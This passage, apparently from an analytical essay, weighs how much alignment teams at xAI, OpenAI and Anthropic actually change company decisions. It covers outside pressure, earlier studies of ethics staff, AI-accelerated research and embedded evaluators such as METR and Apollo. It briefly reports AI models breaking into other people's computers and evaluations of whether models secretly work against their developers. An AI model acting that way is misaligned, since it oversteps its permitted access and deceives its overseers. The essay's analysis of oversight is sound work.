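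Estimates of the total workforce also disagree. Olson puts DeepMind's at about 4,000, while LinkedIn listed 10,219 people there in July 2026. That month, LinkedIn listed more than 26,000 people across DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Olson's 373 would be less than 1.5% of that total.

The counts are too rough for fine comparisons between companies, but they suggest that the share of staff working on alignment probably doesn't explain the cases. In 2022 about a fifth of OpenAI's research staff worked on alignment. Kolter's figure of 200 would be about 2% of the people LinkedIn listed at OpenAI in 2026. Even allowing for the difference between research staff and all staff, the share has probably fallen a long way, yet the clearest case of a model withheld on alignment grounds comes from 2026. A few people who run a trusted test may have more influence than a large department that executives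 don't have to consult.

### A company with almost no team

The best way to measure an alignment team's counterfactual effect would be to compare its company with a similar one that has no such team. The closest example is xAI, Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on Olson's column, reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people.

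Former employees' accounts of xAI match what one would expect of such a company. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026 (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing the company, claiming that it fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). A few months after his dismissal, people's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress others caused a worldwide uproar.

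The small size of xAI's alignment team and its careless releases probably have the same cause, so the releases are weak evidence of what happens without such a team. If Musk thinks of safeguards as censorship, he will hire few people to build them and ignore those he has, and hiring 30 more alignment researchers wouldn't change his mind. xAI was also trying to catch up with its competitors, which gives any company a reason to cut corners. Grok's best-known failure was a content moderation problem, so it provides little evidence about whether an alignment team would have made xAI safer from loss of control, the risk such teams mostly worry about.

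A fairer comparison would need two companies with similar leaders and models, one of which had lost its alignment team for an unrelated reason, and no such pair exists. Even so, xAI helps show what leaders' prior views can explain. Musk has feared AI for longer than most people in the industry. He testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Judging by what leaders say about extinction, one would have expected xAI to have a strong safety team.

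Anthropic's leaders say similar things and have accepted internal reviews, a freeze on training environments and outside inspection. Unlike Musk, they seem willing to let other people's judgement delay them. That willingness also has limits. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026, wrote in a farewell note quoted in Olson's column that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

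### Competition and outside pressure

Competition can explain why safety staff lose arguments in general, but some have won even though competition has been intense ever since ChatGPT's release. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* interviewed more than a dozen people in the industry in 2025, and some described shrinking timelines and less room for safety checks. It also reported a memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff to "turbocharge" their work and stop building "nanny products". Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said in court that people there often talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, and that the company later became more focused on products (NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*).

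The outcomes track what a company would lose from a particular delay more closely than they track the general level of competition. Testing GPT-4o for longer would have meant missing a launch date, whereas OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and still sell other models, and Anthropic gave up only a day of internal use to check Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody has yet seen an alignment team get its way when that would have left its company with nothing to sell while a competitor moved ahead.

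In most of the cases where a company made a significant sacrifice to change course, it faced outside pressure. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within days of an article about them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their models had broken into other people's computers. Outsiders don't deserve all the credit, though. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. On this account, an article is most effective when employees care about the problem it describes. An alignment team that has spent years explaining the risks could make them care more, even if it never wins an argument about a release.

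That would be a real effect, but these cases don't provide a way to measure it. They do show that outside pressure usually comes late. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in the Hugging Face break-in and about 80 other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make executives listen next time, but an existential catastrophe may leave no chance to apply the lesson.

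### What happened to ethics teams

Technology companies employed people to work on bias, privacy and other social harms well before most of them had alignment teams. Several researchers have asked these people how much they could change at their companies.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd used interviews and fieldwork to study "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that three common industry assumptions shaped what these staff could do: that clever engineers could work out what was right, that ethical problems needed technical fixes, and that any fix had to suit the market. Ethics owners who accepted these assumptions could make some kinds of changes but not others.

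Alignment staff can make the same bargain. Looking for common ground with commercial teams, as Neel Nanda advises, is a good way to get a monitor adopted. It would be much less help to someone who thinks the company should stop building more powerful models, because no code will make stopping commercially attractive.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents about what helped or hindered responsible AI work and how it could be better organised. Companies commonly acted only after outside pressure such as bad press, and much of the work depended on individuals who got little credit for it in performance evaluations. The practitioners wanted companies to look for problems earlier and to make this work part of ordinary jobs. OpenAI's new rules after GPT-4o and its new test for unauthorised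 attacks after the Hugging Face break-in closely follow the reactive pattern.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) covers work even closer to the cases here. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers set goals with metrics, but the workers' concerns were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

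A reader of that paper in 2023 could have predicted much of what happened at OpenAI over the next three years, including the rushed tests of GPT-4o, the weight the company gave to users' ratings and its repeated reorganisations of safety staff.

These findings may not fully apply to alignment teams. All three studies rely heavily on what ethics staff said about their own work, and people remember the arguments they lost. None of the studies compared products from companies with and without such staff, so they can't show how much the staff changed. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over ethics staff. They are scarce and highly paid, many can train models, and some of the faults they look for make a product worse. But they often have to argue about harms that have never happened, while ethics staff could point to users who had already been harmed.

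### When AI systems do the research

Most of the argument for internal influence assumes that people make the decisions, which is becoming less true at Anthropic. METR spent about 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and adds that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants.

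Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These answers deserve some scepticism, since METR's earlier research had found that people judge such gains badly. If everybody were 12 times as productive and nothing else held the work back, progress would have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

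Even the smaller number matters for an alignment team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run involves 1,000 small decisions, and that a team's conversations with colleagues improve one in ten of the decisions people make. The team improves 100 decisions if people make all of them, but only ten if AI agents take over 900. The decisions left to people might be the most important ones, in which case the loss would be smaller than it looks. But the people making them would also be fewer and more senior, and an ordinary alignment researcher seldom meets such people.

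The other mechanisms would change too. A workshop for engineers has less effect if the engineers no longer write most of the code. Moving a capabilities researcher to alignment slows capabilities work less if a model can take over the researcher's old work. The alignment team may instead most need computing power, which Superalignment could not get. Employees would also lose some of the bargaining power that brought Altman back in 2023, because a threat to resign is weaker when the company needs fewer people.

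The faster a company develops AI, the more progress it loses while waiting for consultation. At nearly twice its old rate, Anthropic loses almost as much progress in a one-month delay as it used to lose in two. Reviewers can also use AI to work faster, but some tests require watching what a model does over weeks of real use, which is impossible in a 24-hour review.

Public release is also becoming a less useful point at which to give advice. METR identified three internal models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October and which accounted for much of the acceleration. None had gone on sale when METR reported, so a team with a say only over public releases would have had no influence over them.

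Automation might greatly increase the influence of whoever decides how a company's models behave. If Claude does more of Anthropic's research, decisions about its behavior will affect more of the company's work than anyone could by persuading colleagues in conversation. According to Olson, one person was the primary author of the 84-page document that sets out Claude's values. An alignment team that could reliably make a model honest about its results and cautious with its permissions would in effect be choosing the character of most of its future colleagues. But nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, so the team would have to largely solve alignment before it could influence the company this way.

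METR's findings may soon test Anthropic's rules. The delays that Anthropic still promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy apply only once a model can compress two years of AI progress into one, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to that pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing it wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, because the promise also depends on what its competitors can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

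### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR researchers as they would to alignment colleagues.

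OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. So an alignment researcher who had lost an argument over a launch could tell Apollo, and the public might still never hear about it.

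Outside reviewers can give internal staff more influence. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI doing AI research, and Anthropic showed it a draft of the internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An executive who ignores an internal reviewer now has to consider that an outsider may read the same objection and publish a similar one. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a small and badly framed staff survey, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that acceleration in Anthropic's data.

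The later investigation also shows that internal review can miss problems or fail to correct them. Anthropic's August Risk Report had to go through internal review. METR read both the public and private versions and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The reviewers may have missed this, objected and been overruled, or accepted it because the private version was franker. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

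How well outside evaluators could replace an alignment team depends on how much they rely on it. If the team finds 60% of serious problems and the evaluators, working independently, find 50%, together they would find 80%. Closing the team would then lower the total by 30 points, half of what the team would find alone. But if the evaluators would find only 20% without insiders telling them where to look, closing the team would lower the total by 60 points. These numbers are invented, but METR's work looks more like the second case, because it relied on Anthropic's staff for data, interviews and answers to its questions.

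For that reason, OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026 is worrying. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that its investigation had found more than their open letter described, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

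Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to withdraw from METR, and the November agreement counts against that. The effect on other employees could last longer. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If employees stop talking to the outside evaluators OpenAI has let in, those evaluators won't know where to look.

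Evaluators have weaknesses of their own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Some evaluators also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a business group together. Some evaluators have signed an open letter against such arrangements. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but it says the companies it assesses, including xAI, have given it free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has some of the same reasons to be polite that an employee has.

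Audits required by law would remove part of that dependence, since a company couldn't end one because it disliked the result. So far the companies' promises are voluntary. Wiblin reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations. After heavy criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill to let states set standards for evaluators. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to object, but pointed out that the way the company had pushed the bill made this hard. A team that reviews models before release may have no say over what its employer's lobbyists ask for.

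A legal requirement would probably lead companies to hire more safety staff to prepare evidence and answer auditors' questions. But alignment researchers might then spend most of the week documenting that existing safeguards meet a standard, which would leave them less time to persuade anybody that the standard is too low. On the other hand, a researcher who wanted to delay a release could tell executives that the model would fail its audit, which is an easier argument to win than one about a danger nobody has seen.
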